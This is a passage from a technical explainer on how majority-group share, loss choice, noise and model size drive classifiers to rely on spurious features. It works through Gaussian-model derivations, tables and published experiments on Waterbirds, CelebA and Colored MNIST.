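| 0 (core feature only) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% | 60.5% |
| 1 | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 43.8% |
| 10 (best for the majority) | 99.95% | 38.8% |
| x₂ only | 99.92% | 37.6% |

The table uses m = 1 and γ = 0.1. Differentiating the formulas shows that majority accuracy rises until k = 1/γ, while minority accuracy falls at every k above −γ. Between k = 0 and k = 1/γ, relying more on the spurious feature therefore always raises accuracy in the majority context and lowers it in the minority one. Most of the harm occurs at small k, with minority accuracy falling by 24 points between k = 0 and k = 0.5 but by only 5 between k = 2 and k = 10.

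Worst-context accuracy is highest at k = 0. A positive k lowers minority accuracy below Φ(m), and a negative k lowers majority accuracy below Φ(m), so no linear classifier of these features can exceed 84.1% in both contexts. Separate linear classifiers for each context would reach 99.95% in the majority context and 85.3% in the minority context. The single robust classifier is therefore almost 16 points less accurate than this in the majority context, but only 1.2 points less accurate in the minority context.

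*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* derives the same optimum in a Gaussian model with equal noise in both groups. With a core signal of 1 and a spurious signal of 2, a single linear classifier has an error of at least 15.9% in its worse group, and achieves 15.9% only by ignoring the spurious feature. Separate classifiers would have an error of 1.3% in each group. The best single classifier therefore raises the error equally in both groups, because the spurious feature is as informative in the minority group, where its direction is reversed, as in the majority.

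### The limit as the majority share approaches one

As p approaches one, the minority context's weight in the training average approaches zero, so the classifier approaches the one that is best for the majority context alone. For independent Gaussian features, that classifier weights each feature in proportion to its mean divided by its variance, which is m for x₁ and m/γ for x₂. The reliance ratio therefore approaches 1/γ.

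Putting k = 1/γ into the two formulas gives the theorem that Ghosal and colleagues state for ERM:

majority accuracy → Φ( m√(1 + 1/γ) )

minority accuracy → Φ( −m(1 − γ) / √(γ² + 1/γ) ).

With m = 1 and γ = 0.1, k approaches 10, and ERM's accuracy approaches 99.95% in the majority context and 38.8% in the minority context. The core feature alone gives 84.1% in both, so ERM gains about 16 points in the majority context and loses about 45 in the minority context.

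The paper assumes that γ is much smaller than one, but any γ below one makes k exceed 1 in the limit, which puts minority accuracy below one half. Reducing γ does not necessarily make the failure worse, because it increases k but also makes x₂ noisier in the minority context, so mistakes there become closer to random. For m = 1, the limiting minority accuracy is lowest, at about 35%, when γ is about 0.31.

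A stronger signal makes the failure worse. At m = 3 and γ = 0.1, the core feature alone gives 99.87% accuracy in both contexts, which leaves at most 0.13 points to gain in the majority context. The limiting classifier still has k = 10, and its minority accuracy is only 19.7%. When the minority context's weight in the average is close enough to zero, even a tiny improvement in the majority context outweighs an 80-point loss in the minority context.

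### What the theorem requires of the loss and the weights

The proof replaces the exponential loss with the error rate on the grounds that the exponential loss is classification-calibrated, but this step does not hold in general. Calibration means that minimising the loss over all possible functions also minimises the error rate. Over a restricted class, such as linear classifiers with bounded weights, the classifier that minimises the loss may not minimise the error rate.

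*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, 2012) studies how far the error rate of a linear predictor that minimises a surrogate loss can be from the lowest error rate. Its guarantees compare the loss minimiser's error with the best predictor's error at some safety margin, a weaker benchmark than the lowest error rate. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives guarantees for particular model classes, including linear functions and networks with one hidden layer.

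In the Gaussian model, a direct calculation can replace the disputed step. If the margin is normal with mean a and variance v, the average exponential loss is e^(−a + v/2). At p = 1, ERM therefore minimises

−m(w₁ + w₂) + (w₁² + γw₂²)/2.

Without a bound on the weights, the minimiser is w₁ = m and w₂ = m/γ. This gives k = 1/γ, so the theorem's limit is correct in this case.

This solution has length m√(1 + 1/γ²), which is about 10 in the example. The paper allows a length of only 1. If the core noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the paper's original units, the bound rules this solution out, and k must instead satisfy

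k − 1 = (1 − γ)k / (m√(1 + k²)).

For m = 1 and γ = 0.1, this gives k ≈ 1.79, with 99.2% accuracy in the majority context and 44.6% in the minority context. Small weights keep the scores small, so the exponential loss depends mainly on the average margin, to which both features contribute equally. Differences in noise then matter less, and the two weights stay closer together.

The effect of the bound depends on the units. If the original core noise had a standard deviation above about 10 and m stayed at 1, the unconstrained solution would fit within the bound and the theorem would hold as stated. In either case, k exceeds 1 in the limit, so ERM does worse than chance in the minority context, and the bound affects only how much worse.

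In the example without the bound, p must exceed about 0.9999 for k to pass 1, and the minority share must fall to about two in a trillion for k to reach 2. This is because x₂ is so noisy in the minority context that a large weight on it produces some enormous mistakes, which the exponential loss penalises heavily. With the bound, k passes 1 at about p = 0.998. If the linear classifier minimised the error rate directly, k would pass 1 at about p = 0.74.

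The 38.8% is therefore a mathematical limit that no real dataset would approach under this loss. The bounded classifier gets near its own, milder limit of 44.6% at more realistic shares. Neither figure is a good estimate of how ERM would perform at p = 0.95.

### How noise in the minority context softens the failure

The variance of 1/γ in the minority context is a modelling choice, and it makes relying on the reversed feature look much less harmful than it can be. If the feature consistently indicated the wrong label, a classifier that relied on it should be wrong nearly every time. Here the feature is mostly noise in the minority context, so the classifier's accuracy is closer to 50% than to zero.

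Suppose that x₂ has variance γ in both contexts, so that only the sign of its mean changes. Majority accuracy is the same as before, and so is the limiting k, which depends only on the majority context. Minority accuracy becomes

Φ( m(1 − k) / √(1 + γk²) ).

At k = 10 this is 0.3%, compared with 38.8% in the original model. At k ≈ 1.79, the limit under the norm bound, it is 24.7% instead of 44.6%. The failure also begins at a much smaller majority share, with k passing 1 at about p = 0.90 under the exponential loss without the bound.

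Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a more general version of this formula. They allow any number of Gaussian features, as long as the covariance is the same in every group, and they assume that the minority groups are almost absent from training. In the usual case, where the classifier leans towards the spurious feature, the error in the worst group is

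Φ( S/2 − C/2 ).

S is the change in the average score when the spurious attribute changes and the label stays fixed. C is the change when the label changes and the attribute stays fixed. Both are measured in standard deviations of the score within a group. In the equal-noise example at k = 10, S/2 is about 3.02 and C/2 about 0.30, so the formula gives an error of 99.7%, which matches the 0.3% accuracy above.

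The general formula implies that the classifier does worse than chance when the spurious attribute moves its score more than the label does. With one core feature and one spurious feature whose means are equal in size, this condition becomes k > 1.

Which noise assumption is more realistic depends on the problem. Park and colleagues justify a shared covariance by citing earlier findings that the internal features of deep networks have much the same covariance in every group. Waterbirds also seems closer to equal noise, since a forest looks much the same behind a waterbird as behind a landbird. The driving example fits the original model better, because away from a crossing, a neighbour's braking is mostly irrelevant to whether the self-driving car should stop and isn't a reliable sign that it should keep going.

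### Simulations with linear models and a small network

Ghosal and colleagues also trained classifiers on data from their model. They fitted linear classifiers, first in the limit of unlimited data and then with 100 training examples, and a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on a finite sample. In each case they varied γ and plotted the average test accuracy, with equal weight on each of the two contexts, and its spread over five runs.

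Ghosal and colleagues report that, with unlimited data, the linear ERM classifier's accuracy in the minority context fell below chance because it relied too heavily on x₂, as their theorem predicts. A classifier restricted to the core feature had a higher balanced average accuracy, although it was less accurate in the majority context.

These plots are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the paper does not list the majority share or the signal strength used in the runs, and a balanced average hides much of the difference between contexts. At m = 1 and γ = 0.1, the balanced average would be 69.4% in the theorem's limit and 71.9% in the limit with bounded weights, so the two would be hard to tell apart on such a plot.

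The network experiment addresses the objection that ERM fails only because no single linear classifier suits both contexts. A network with a hidden layer can weight x₂ according to x₃, and Ghosal and colleagues note that this class contains predictors that are close to optimal in both contexts. ERM still did worse than their method, which trains on annotations of the features that matter. They attribute this to inefficient use of a limited sample.

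If so, the cause is limited data, whereas the theorem assumes unlimited data. The experiment therefore shows that a more flexible model can still fail, but it does not extend the theorem to networks.

In this model, a network could avoid much of the failure without the cue. In the example, x₂ lies outside the range from −2 to 2 for about 55% of minority examples but for fewer than 0.1% of majority ones, so its size is evidence of the context. A rule could follow the limiting classifier with k = 10 when x₂ is inside that range and use only x₁ when it is outside. Minority accuracy would then rise from 38.8% to about 68%, while majority accuracy would fall by about 0.01 percentage points. This rule has higher average accuracy than the limiting classifier whenever the minority share is above about 0.04%.

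A model cannot infer the context from the size of x₂ if x₂ has variance γ in both contexts, because its size then has the same distribution in each. If the cue is also missing, the context is ambiguous, as in the two-feature example without a cue, so a more flexible model no longer avoids the failure.

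## How the effect grows with the majority's share

Ghosal and colleagues prove their theorem only in the limit as p approaches one, so it is of little use for a dataset with a majority share of 0.9 or 0.95. Their exponential loss gives no simple formula for the weights at other shares, but squared loss does. The calculation below keeps their Gaussian model and changes only the loss, to show how reliance on the spurious feature grows as the minority context becomes rarer.

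### A formula for the reliance ratio

Squared loss treats the label as the number +1 or −1 and the classifier's score as a guess at that number. ERM with unlimited data then minimises the average of

(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − w₃x₃)².

The cue x₃ again gets no weight, because its product with the label, with x₁ or with x₂ averages to zero.

The other two weights depend on a few averages. The product yx₁ averages m. The product yx₂ averages m in the majority context and −m in the minority one, so its pooled average is (2p − 1)m. The square of x₁ averages m² + 1, and the square of x₂ averages m² + pγ + (1 − p)/γ. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives two equations:

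(m² + 1)w₁ + m²(2p − 1)w₂ = m

m²(2p − 1)w₁ + (m² + pγ + (1 − p)/γ)w₂ = (2p − 1)m.

Solving them and dividing w₂ by w₁ gives the reliance ratio:

k(p) = (2p − 1) / ( pγ + (1 − p)/γ + 4m²p(1 − p) ).

The numerator is the average signal in x₂, in units of m. The denominator is the pooled variance of yx₂. Its first two terms are the noise within the two contexts, and the third is the extra spread from the mean switching between m and −m. Each feature's weight is therefore proportional to its average signal divided by its variance. For x₁ the signal is m and the variance is 1 at every p, so the mix changes only the weight on x₂ relative to x₁. For cross-entropy loss in their shared-covariance model, Park and colleagues derive a solution of the same form, the inverse covariance times a difference in means.

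At p = 0.5, the signals from the two contexts cancel and k is zero. As p rises, the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks (its slope, γ − 1/γ − 4m²(2p − 1), is negative), so k rises to 1/γ at p = 1. This is the same limit as under the unbounded exponential loss.

### Accuracy at each majority share

Putting k(p) into the two accuracy formulas gives the following values for m = 1 and γ = 0.1.

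| Majority share p | Reliance ratio k | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average on the training mix | Average on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 86.5% | 80.3% | 84.6% | 83.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 93.7% | 58.8% | 90.2% | 76.3% |
| 0.95 | 1.15 | 97.8% | 48.4% | 95.4% | 73.1% |
| 0.99 | 4.11 | 99.9% | 40.6% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| 0.999 | 8.76 | 99.95% | 39.0% | 99.9% | 69.5% |

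Minority accuracy falls below one half when k passes 1, at p ≈ 0.943. With each increase in p, average accuracy rises on the training mix and falls on an even mix, and the accuracy gap between the contexts widens. The monotonicity proof guarantees a widening gap only for the loss that training minimises. The accuracy gap also widens here because k stays in the range where more reliance on the spurious feature always helps the majority context and harms the minority one.

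The threshold is 0.943 for squared loss, 0.74 for the error rate and 0.998 for the bounded exponential loss. Squared loss falls between the other two because it penalises large mistakes more heavily than the error rate does and less heavily than the exponential loss does.

### Why reliance climbs late and accuracy falls early

The reliance ratio k changes most when p is close to one. At p = 0.99, the pooled variance of yx₂ is about 0.239. Noise in the minority context adds 0.100 of that and the switching mean adds another 0.040, so a context with 1% of the examples contributes more than half of the variance that limits the weight on x₂. Without those examples, this variance drops to 0.1 and k more than doubles. k reaches half of its limit of 10 only when the minority share falls to about 0.7%.

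Minority accuracy falls by 32 points between p = 0.7 and p = 0.95, although k rises by only about 1. Between p = 0.99 and p = 0.999, k more than doubles, but minority accuracy falls by less than 2 points, because once x₂ dominates the score, giving it more weight rarely changes the sign. The numerator and denominator of the accuracy formula then both grow in proportion to k, so the result approaches Φ(−m√γ), the 37.6% accuracy of a classifier that uses x₂ alone.

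Most of the loss in minority accuracy therefore occurs before the imbalance looks extreme. At p = 0.9, where k is 0.55, minority accuracy has already dropped by 25 points, although someone who checked only the weights would see little reliance on the spurious feature.

In the two-valued example without a cue, minority accuracy dropped abruptly from 80% to 5% at p = 5/6, even though the weights change smoothly. Least squares gives k = 0.81 at p = 0.8 and k = 1.59 at p = 0.9, with no jump in between. The two features are equally large in every example, so when they disagree, the one with the larger weight determines the prediction. The predictions for all those examples therefore flip together at k = 1. With Gaussian features, the prediction for an example that x₂ gets wrong and x₁ gets right flips when k exceeds |x₁|/|x₂|. Predictions flip a few at a time because this ratio varies between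 examples.

If a rule relies entirely on a two-valued spurious feature, its minority accuracy cannot fall as the majority's share grows, because it is already zero. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies data in which the label depends jointly on two coordinates, while a spurious third coordinate equals the label in the majority group and its opposite in the minority group. If the majority's share is p, a rule that copies the third coordinate has average accuracy p and minority accuracy zero. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the rule's average accuracy by 9 percentage points, even though it still makes the same prediction for every input.

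### What moves the curve

The majority share at which the classifier becomes worse than chance depends on the features. The table gives minority accuracy under squared loss for several values of the signal strength m and the noise parameter γ.

| m | γ | Core feature only | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | Below chance from p ≈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 84.1% | 58.8% | 48.4% | 40.6% | 0.943 |
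| 0.5 | 0.1 | 69.1% | 52.7% | 48.2% | 45.1% | 0.930 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 34.3% | 0.981 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 55.5% | 46.4% | 38.8% | 0.931 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 84.1% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 50.3% | 0.991 |

When the signal is stronger, the failure starts at a higher majority share but then becomes more severe. With m = 3, the reversal of x₂ between the contexts adds a large term, 4m²p(1 − p), to its pooled variance, which keeps k small until the minority context is nearly absent. Minority accuracy is still 87.5% at p = 0.95 but drops to 34.3% at p = 0.99. A majority share of 0.95 is therefore less harmful here than when the signal is weaker.

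The effect of γ is less straightforward, because a small γ makes x₂ cleaner in the majority context but noisier in the minority one. For m = 1, the threshold value of p at which the classifier falls below chance is lowest, at about 0.92, when γ is near 0.3. The threshold rises towards one as γ becomes smaller or larger.

Giving x₂ the same variance γ in both contexts removes this conflict. The formula becomes

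k(p) = (2p − 1) / ( γ + 4m²p(1 − p) ).

For m = 1 and γ = 0.1, minority accuracy now falls below chance at about p = 0.83. It is 26% at p = 0.9, 7% at p = 0.95 and less than 1% at p = 0.99. The levelling off near 39% in the main example therefore depends on the extra noise in the minority context.

Image experiments by Bell and colleagues support the directions of change that the formula predicts. They defined a score for how much difficulty a spurious correlation adds to a task and tested it on altered versions of the standard datasets. The score rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, it fell when they added noise to the background and rose when they added noise to the bird. Similarly, in the Gaussian model, noise added to x₂ in both contexts enlarges the denominator and lowers k, while noise added to x₁ raises k in proportion to the core feature's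 variance. The experiments support only the directions, because the score measures the difficulty of a task and not a model's weights.

Sagawa and colleagues ran a simulation in which they varied the majority share and the relative noise of the two features, keeping the noise equal in both contexts. A larger majority share raised worst-group error in both small and large models. However, they trained the models on an objective that weights every group equally. With unlimited data, that objective would not depend on p, so their result must come from the limited sample and cannot confirm the formula for k(p).

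The formula also depends on the core feature predicting the label imperfectly. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses data in which the label is a linear function of the core features plus independent noise. Unpenalised least squares then learns no spurious correlation, however strongly the spurious feature correlates with the core features, because it adds no information about the label beyond what they provide. In the Gaussian model, x₁ is a noisy measurement of the label, so the spurious feature improves the prediction by providing a second measurement. If the noise in x₁ shrinks to zero, so does k, at any majority share.

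### A flexible model on similar data

Part of the effect might arise because a linear classifier cannot represent every rule. The simulation by Kim and colleagues helps to check this because it uses TabPFN, which is not limited to linear rules. The core feature has mean ±0.5 and standard deviation 0.6. The spurious feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation 0.5, and indicates the right label in the majority groups and the wrong one in the minority groups. Kim and colleagues raised the majority share in training from 0.5 to 0.9 and always tested on an even mix.

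These numbers determine the best possible rule for each training mix. At p = 0.5, the rule uses only the core feature and is right about 80% of the time in every group. At p = 0.9, it is right about 97% of the time in the majority groups and 35% in the minority groups, which averages to 66% on an even mix.

TabPFN's average accuracy of about 66% at that share matches the calculation. Its worst-group accuracy is about 31%, which is somewhat below 35%, as expected for the lowest of four group accuracies on a finite test sample. TabPFN therefore seems to have done nearly as well as any model could on its training mix. Its flexibility doesn't prevent it from relying on the spurious feature, because nothing in these data identifies the context.

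### The deployment mix at which reliance pays

Reliance on x₂ is a mistake only for some deployment mixes. In the main example, the classifier trained at p = 0.99 is right 99.9% of the time in the majority context and 40.6% in the minority one. If the majority context supplies a share q of the examples in deployment,

accuracy = 0.999q + 0.406(1 − q).

A classifier that uses only the core feature scores 84.1% whatever q is. The trained classifier scores about 16 points higher than this in the majority context and about 44 points lower in the minority context. Their overall accuracies are equal when q ≈ 0.73, and the trained classifier is more accurate only if majority examples are at least 2.8 times as common as minority ones.

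| Deployment share q | Trained at p = 0.99 | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.3% | 84.1% |
| 0.8 | 88.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.73 | 84% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 46.5% | 84.1% |

A model can lose accuracy after deployment even if it used the right features. If the majority context's share q falls from 0.99 to 0.8, the trained classifier loses 11 points of accuracy but is still more accurate than the classifier that ignores x₂. Ignoring x₂ gives higher average accuracy only when q is below about 0.75.

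The break-even share hardly depends on how lopsided the training data were. It is 0.73 for a classifier trained at p = 0.9, 0.72 at p = 0.95 and 0.74 at p = 0.999, because the gain in the majority context and the loss in the minority one grow roughly in proportion. Below the break-even share, a classifier trained at a higher p falls further behind the core-only one. On an even mix, it is about 8 points worse when trained at p = 0.9 and almost 15 points worse at p = 0.999.

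### Why ordinary validation misses the failure

Developers usually choose between models by their average accuracy on a validation set, which is a random part of the collected data held back from training and so has the same mix as the training data. At p = 0.99, the classifier that relies on x₂ scores 99.3% on this set and the core-only classifier scores 84.1%. The higher-scoring classifier is the wrong choice for anyone who expects an even mix, and a larger validation set would only make that choice more certain.

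*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports a milder case from preference learning, where a model learns to predict which of two options people prefer. Adding tied pairs to the training data reduced the model's reliance on spurious features. Accuracy on data like the training data fell from 86.0% to 84.2%, while accuracy on data where the spurious features carry no information rose from 71.0% to 81.1%. Anyone choosing between the two models by ordinary validation, which uses data like the training data, would therefore have picked the original.

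In medical imaging the difference can be much larger. The classifiers in *SpurBreast* (2025), a dataset of breast MRI scans, were nearly perfect in training and validation when the scanner's magnetic field strength or the image's vertical alignment correlated with the label, but their test accuracy was about 50%. The researchers had kept the version of each model with the highest validation accuracy, which did not prevent the drop.

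Measuring each context separately reveals the problem, provided that someone has recorded the contexts. Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples and p = 0.99. About 100 of them come from the minority context, and the classifier gets about 59 of those wrong, against only 9 of the 9,900 majority examples. The standard error of the measured minority accuracy is

√(0.406 × 0.594 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 points, while the standard error of the overall average is below 0.1 points.

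A hundred minority cases are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 40.6% from the core-only classifier's 84.1%, but too few to show that the classifier with 40.6% accuracy is worse than chance, or to choose between two remedies that differ by 5 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,400 minority cases, which would require drawing about 240,000 examples at random.

The method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* allows for this noise in its choice of model complexity. It lets validation accuracy in the worst estimated group drop by up to 1.96 standard errors. With 100 cases and an accuracy near 40%, that is almost 10 percentage points.

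When minority groups are rarer, there are even fewer examples on which to measure performance. One of that paper's benchmarks is a five-class version of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training images. Its 6,000 validation images have no such correlation. If they had the training mix, only about 30 would have a mismatched colour, spread over 20 combinations of class and colour.

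Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested remedies with little data and the same strong correlation in training and validation. They found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection and tuning unreliable. They also point out that many earlier evaluations used validation sets with plenty of minority examples, which makes a remedy look easier to tune than it would be in practice.

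## Limited data: small weights and memorised exceptions

In the Gaussian model, the spurious feature lowers the average error because the core feature does not perfectly predict the label. But on Waterbirds, a large network can fit every training image with or without the background, so whether it relies on the background depends on which solution training reaches. Training a linear model tends to find the smallest weights that fit the data, and those weights may use the spurious feature even when the core feature alone would be enough.

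### Four points and no failure

Suppose the core feature x₁ equals the label y in every example, while x₂ equals y in the majority context and −y in the minority one. All the examples lie on four points. Any classifier whose weight on x₁ is larger than the absolute value of its weight on x₂ classifies every example correctly, so the training error does not determine the weight on x₂.

The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by their squared norm w₁² + w₂², of all linear classifiers that keep y × score at 1 or more for every training example. If a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the log loss or the exponential loss approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier as training continues indefinitely.

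The four points impose only two conditions:

majority: w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

minority: w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the majority and minority conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The classifier ignores x₂ at every majority share p below one, because a single minority example imposes the same condition as a thousand at the same point. At p = 1 the minority condition disappears and the solution jumps to w₁ = w₂ = 1/2, which halves the squared norm.

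Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, used these four points to pose a puzzle. The points seem to have the essential structure of datasets such as Waterbirds, yet the max-margin classifier does not fail on them. (Gradient descent that stops after a finite time does keep some weight on x₂, a separate effect that they call statistical skew.)

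### Geometric skew

Real core features are clearer in some examples than in others. Suppose that x₁ equals y times a strength u, and that the weakest majority example in the training data has u = 0.5. The minority context has far fewer examples, so its weakest one is likely to be less extreme, say u = 2. The conditions become

majority: 0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

minority: 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs w₁ = 2, with a squared norm of 4. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.6, with a squared norm of 1. This classifier gets every training example right but gets new minority examples wrong when u is below 0.75. Adding one minority example with u = 0.5 to the training data would have made w₂ zero.

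Nagarajan and colleagues use the term "geometric skew" for the gap between the weights needed for all the data and the weights needed for the minority alone. Let V be the smallest weight norm that lets the core features separate every training example by a margin of 1. Let v be the smallest norm that does this for the minority examples while keeping the majority examples on the correct side. In the example, V = 2 and v = 0.5.

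The two norms determine whether the shortcut is cheaper. If the spurious feature is ±1, a weight of 1 on it gives every majority example the required margin and takes 1 away from every minority example. Doubling the minority's core classifier restores the balance, since 2 − 1 = 1. The squared norm of the combination is 1 + 4v², so it beats the core features alone when

1 + 4v² < V².

For large V, this means that v must be less than about half of V.

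### Bounds on the spurious weight

Nagarajan and colleagues turn this comparison into a theorem about tasks that ought to be easy. The core features determine the label completely and have the same distribution in every context. The spurious feature takes two values, is independent of the core features given the label, and arrives as a separate input. With r = v/V and a spurious feature of ±1, the informal version of the theorem bounds its weight in the max-margin classifier:

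1 − 2√r ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/r − 1.

The upper bound holds because, with a spurious weight of w₂, the core features must give each minority example a margin of at least 1 + w₂. This requires a norm of at least (1 + w₂)v, which cannot exceed V because a norm of V is enough to separate all the examples. The lower bound holds because the core features must give every example a margin of at least 1 − w₂. This requires a norm of at least (1 − w₂)V, which cannot exceed the norm of the shortcut solution, √(1 + 4v²).

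Rearranging the second argument gives a tighter bound than the informal theorem:

w₂ ≥ 1 − 2√(r² + 1/(4V²)).

At r = 0.1 and large V, this requires a spurious weight of at least 0.8, whereas the informal version requires only 0.37. The full theorem adds a condition, roughly that the minority's norm is less than half the majority's, which guarantees a positive weight.

As the minority shrinks, r approaches zero and the spurious weight is at least about 1. When the two contexts are equally common, r is close to one and the upper bound forces the weight towards zero. The theorem therefore links the weight to the majority share only through r. It bounds the weight rather than the error rate, and the model still classifies a new minority example correctly if its core score exceeds w₂.

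Whether more data at the same p would help depends on how V grows. If V levels off because new examples no longer require larger weights, v catches up with it, r approaches one and the reliance on the spurious feature disappears. If the squared norm keeps growing in proportion to the number of examples, r stays near √(1 − p) however large the dataset. At p = 0.95 that is about 0.22, well below one half, so the shortcut still needs smaller weights.

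### Digits, cats and dogs

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the argument on Binary-MNIST, which has the same digit task as Colored MNIST. They passed each image through 50,000 fixed random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate training sets of up to 6,400 images. They then added one input with the value +100 or −100, a magnitude about a tenth of the length of the image's feature vector. In testing, this input always indicated the wrong label.

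The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the share of training examples in which the spurious input matched the label rose from 50% to 100%. Two classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, gave a similar result. On both datasets, the weight norm needed to separate the images by their core features grew with the number of images, as the argument requires. Because the researchers used the max-margin classifier itself, incomplete training cannot explain the drop.

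The researchers observed the growth in norms but did not derive it. They suspect it occurs because larger samples include rarer and harder examples. The evidence is less direct for neural networks, which have no agreed equivalent of the margin, so the researchers instead measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. On CIFAR-10, this distance grew with dataset size under a fixed learning rate but levelled off under a decaying one.

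In another experiment, which is close to a pure mix shift, Nagarajan and colleagues coloured photographs of cats and dogs independently of the label. They made 99.9% of the training images bluish and the rest, about 20 of 18,000, greenish. A residual network, a standard type of deep image classifier, lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when every test image was greenish. The drop in accuracy was smaller when a tenth of the training images were greenish.

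Colour does not predict the label here, so the spurious feature is harder to see. Each picture appears in both the blue and the green channel, strongly in one and faintly in the other. Subtracting the green channel from the blue therefore gives the picture in a bluish image and its negative in a greenish one. Weights on this difference help with bluish images but push predictions the wrong way on greenish ones. The two contexts are easy to tell apart by eye, so a flexible network with unlimited data should not fail. Twenty examples were evidently too few, although this experiment cannot separate the effect of small weights from that of the training path.

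### The cost of memorising exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting memorised examples. Their model has a noisy core feature, a much cleaner spurious feature and many input dimensions that contain only noise. With enough of these dimensions, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. A classifier can then memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights, which corrects the prediction for that example with almost no effect on any other.

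Let L be the squared length of an example's noise vector. Raising that example's margin by an amount D adds D²/L to the squared norm. Suppose the spurious feature is ±1 and has a weight of 1. The majority examples then have the required margin already, while each minority example has a margin of −1 and needs 2 more. The total squared norm is

1 + 4n_min/L.

A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorise every example in which noise leaves that feature too weak or misleading. These examples are a fixed fraction of the whole dataset, so the amount of memorisation grows with n. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some classifier that uses the spurious feature has a squared norm that grows only with n_min, while every classifier that uses the core feature without the spurious one has a squared norm of at least a constant times n/L. Using the spurious feature therefore requires less memorisation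 when the minority is small enough.

The same reasoning gives the cost of any mixture of the two features. If the noise vectors are exactly at right angles, and mᵢ is the margin that the core and spurious features together give example i, the smallest possible squared norm is

w₁² + w₂² + (1/L) × Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ)².

The sum is a training loss called the squared hinge loss. It equals n times a share-weighted average over the two contexts, with the majority's average shortfall multiplied by p and the minority's by 1 − p. Choosing the smallest weights therefore amounts to minimising this average. Although the training error is zero, the mix of contexts still influences the classifier through the size of the weights needed to memorise exceptions.

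This makes it possible to estimate when the failure begins. In one example, the core feature has a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 1, so it is right 84.1% of the time by itself. The spurious feature has no noise, and n is much larger than L. The classifier that minimises the expression above then does worse than chance in the minority context from about p = 0.87. At p = 0.9, its error in that context is about 58%.

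### The theorem and the simulations

Sagawa and colleagues' theorem requires a far more lopsided mix, with p at least 1 − 1/2001, or about 0.9995. It also requires at least 100 minority examples, an almost noiseless spurious feature and a limit on L. Under these conditions, and with enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability over the draw of the data. With no noise inputs, at p = 1 − 1/2001 and in the limit of unlimited data, a classifier trained with equal weight on each group has a worst-group error below 1/4.

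The threshold of 0.9995 seems to come from the method of proof, since the failure starts near 0.87 in the direct calculation. The low-error classifier in the theorem's comparison was trained with equal weighting rather than ERM. Equal weighting makes the spurious feature useless on average, so the classifier relies on the core feature, which gives an error of about 16%. ERM on the same two features would rely on the spurious one even with unlimited data.

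The simulations used 3,000 examples at p = 0.9, with 100 noisy core inputs and 100 cleaner spurious ones. Averaging the core inputs gives a signal as strong as the core signal in the calculation above. Sagawa and colleagues again weighted the groups equally and varied the model's number of random features. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. In very large models the error levelled off at around 55%, close to the 58% from the calculation.

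Two changes to the data support this explanation. Once the spurious inputs carried no signal, making the model larger no longer raised its worst-group error. At p = 0.5, models large enough to fit every training example did better in the worst group than every smaller model. Making the model larger therefore hurts the worst group in this setting only when the spurious inputs carry signal and there are few exceptions to memorise.

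Without equal weighting, the training average alone would favour the spurious feature, because at p = 0.9 that feature is right on 90% of the training examples, compared with about 84% for the core feature. Under ordinary ERM, the worst-group error was above 48% at every model size.

### Model size on CelebA and Waterbirds

The 2020 image experiments follow the same pattern. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ten-layer residual network and varied its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on up to 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed pretrained network. They weighted all groups equally in training, and the errors below are for the worst group.

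| Dataset | Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit all training images | 0% | Above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit all training images | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, by contrast, fell as the models grew. In the large models, the smallest groups (blond men and waterbirds on land) had the highest test error despite having no training error. Memorising the training images in those groups would produce this pattern.

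With ordinary ERM, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size, so these results are not evidence that a larger model makes ERM worse. The small models did well only because of the equal weighting, and that advantage disappeared once the models could fit all the training data.

### Why reweighting stops working

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training example by a chosen factor, usually one that gives rare groups the same total weight as common ones. It has no effect on the max-margin classifier, because that classifier must satisfy y × score ≥ 1 for every training example, and multiplying an example's loss does not change this condition.

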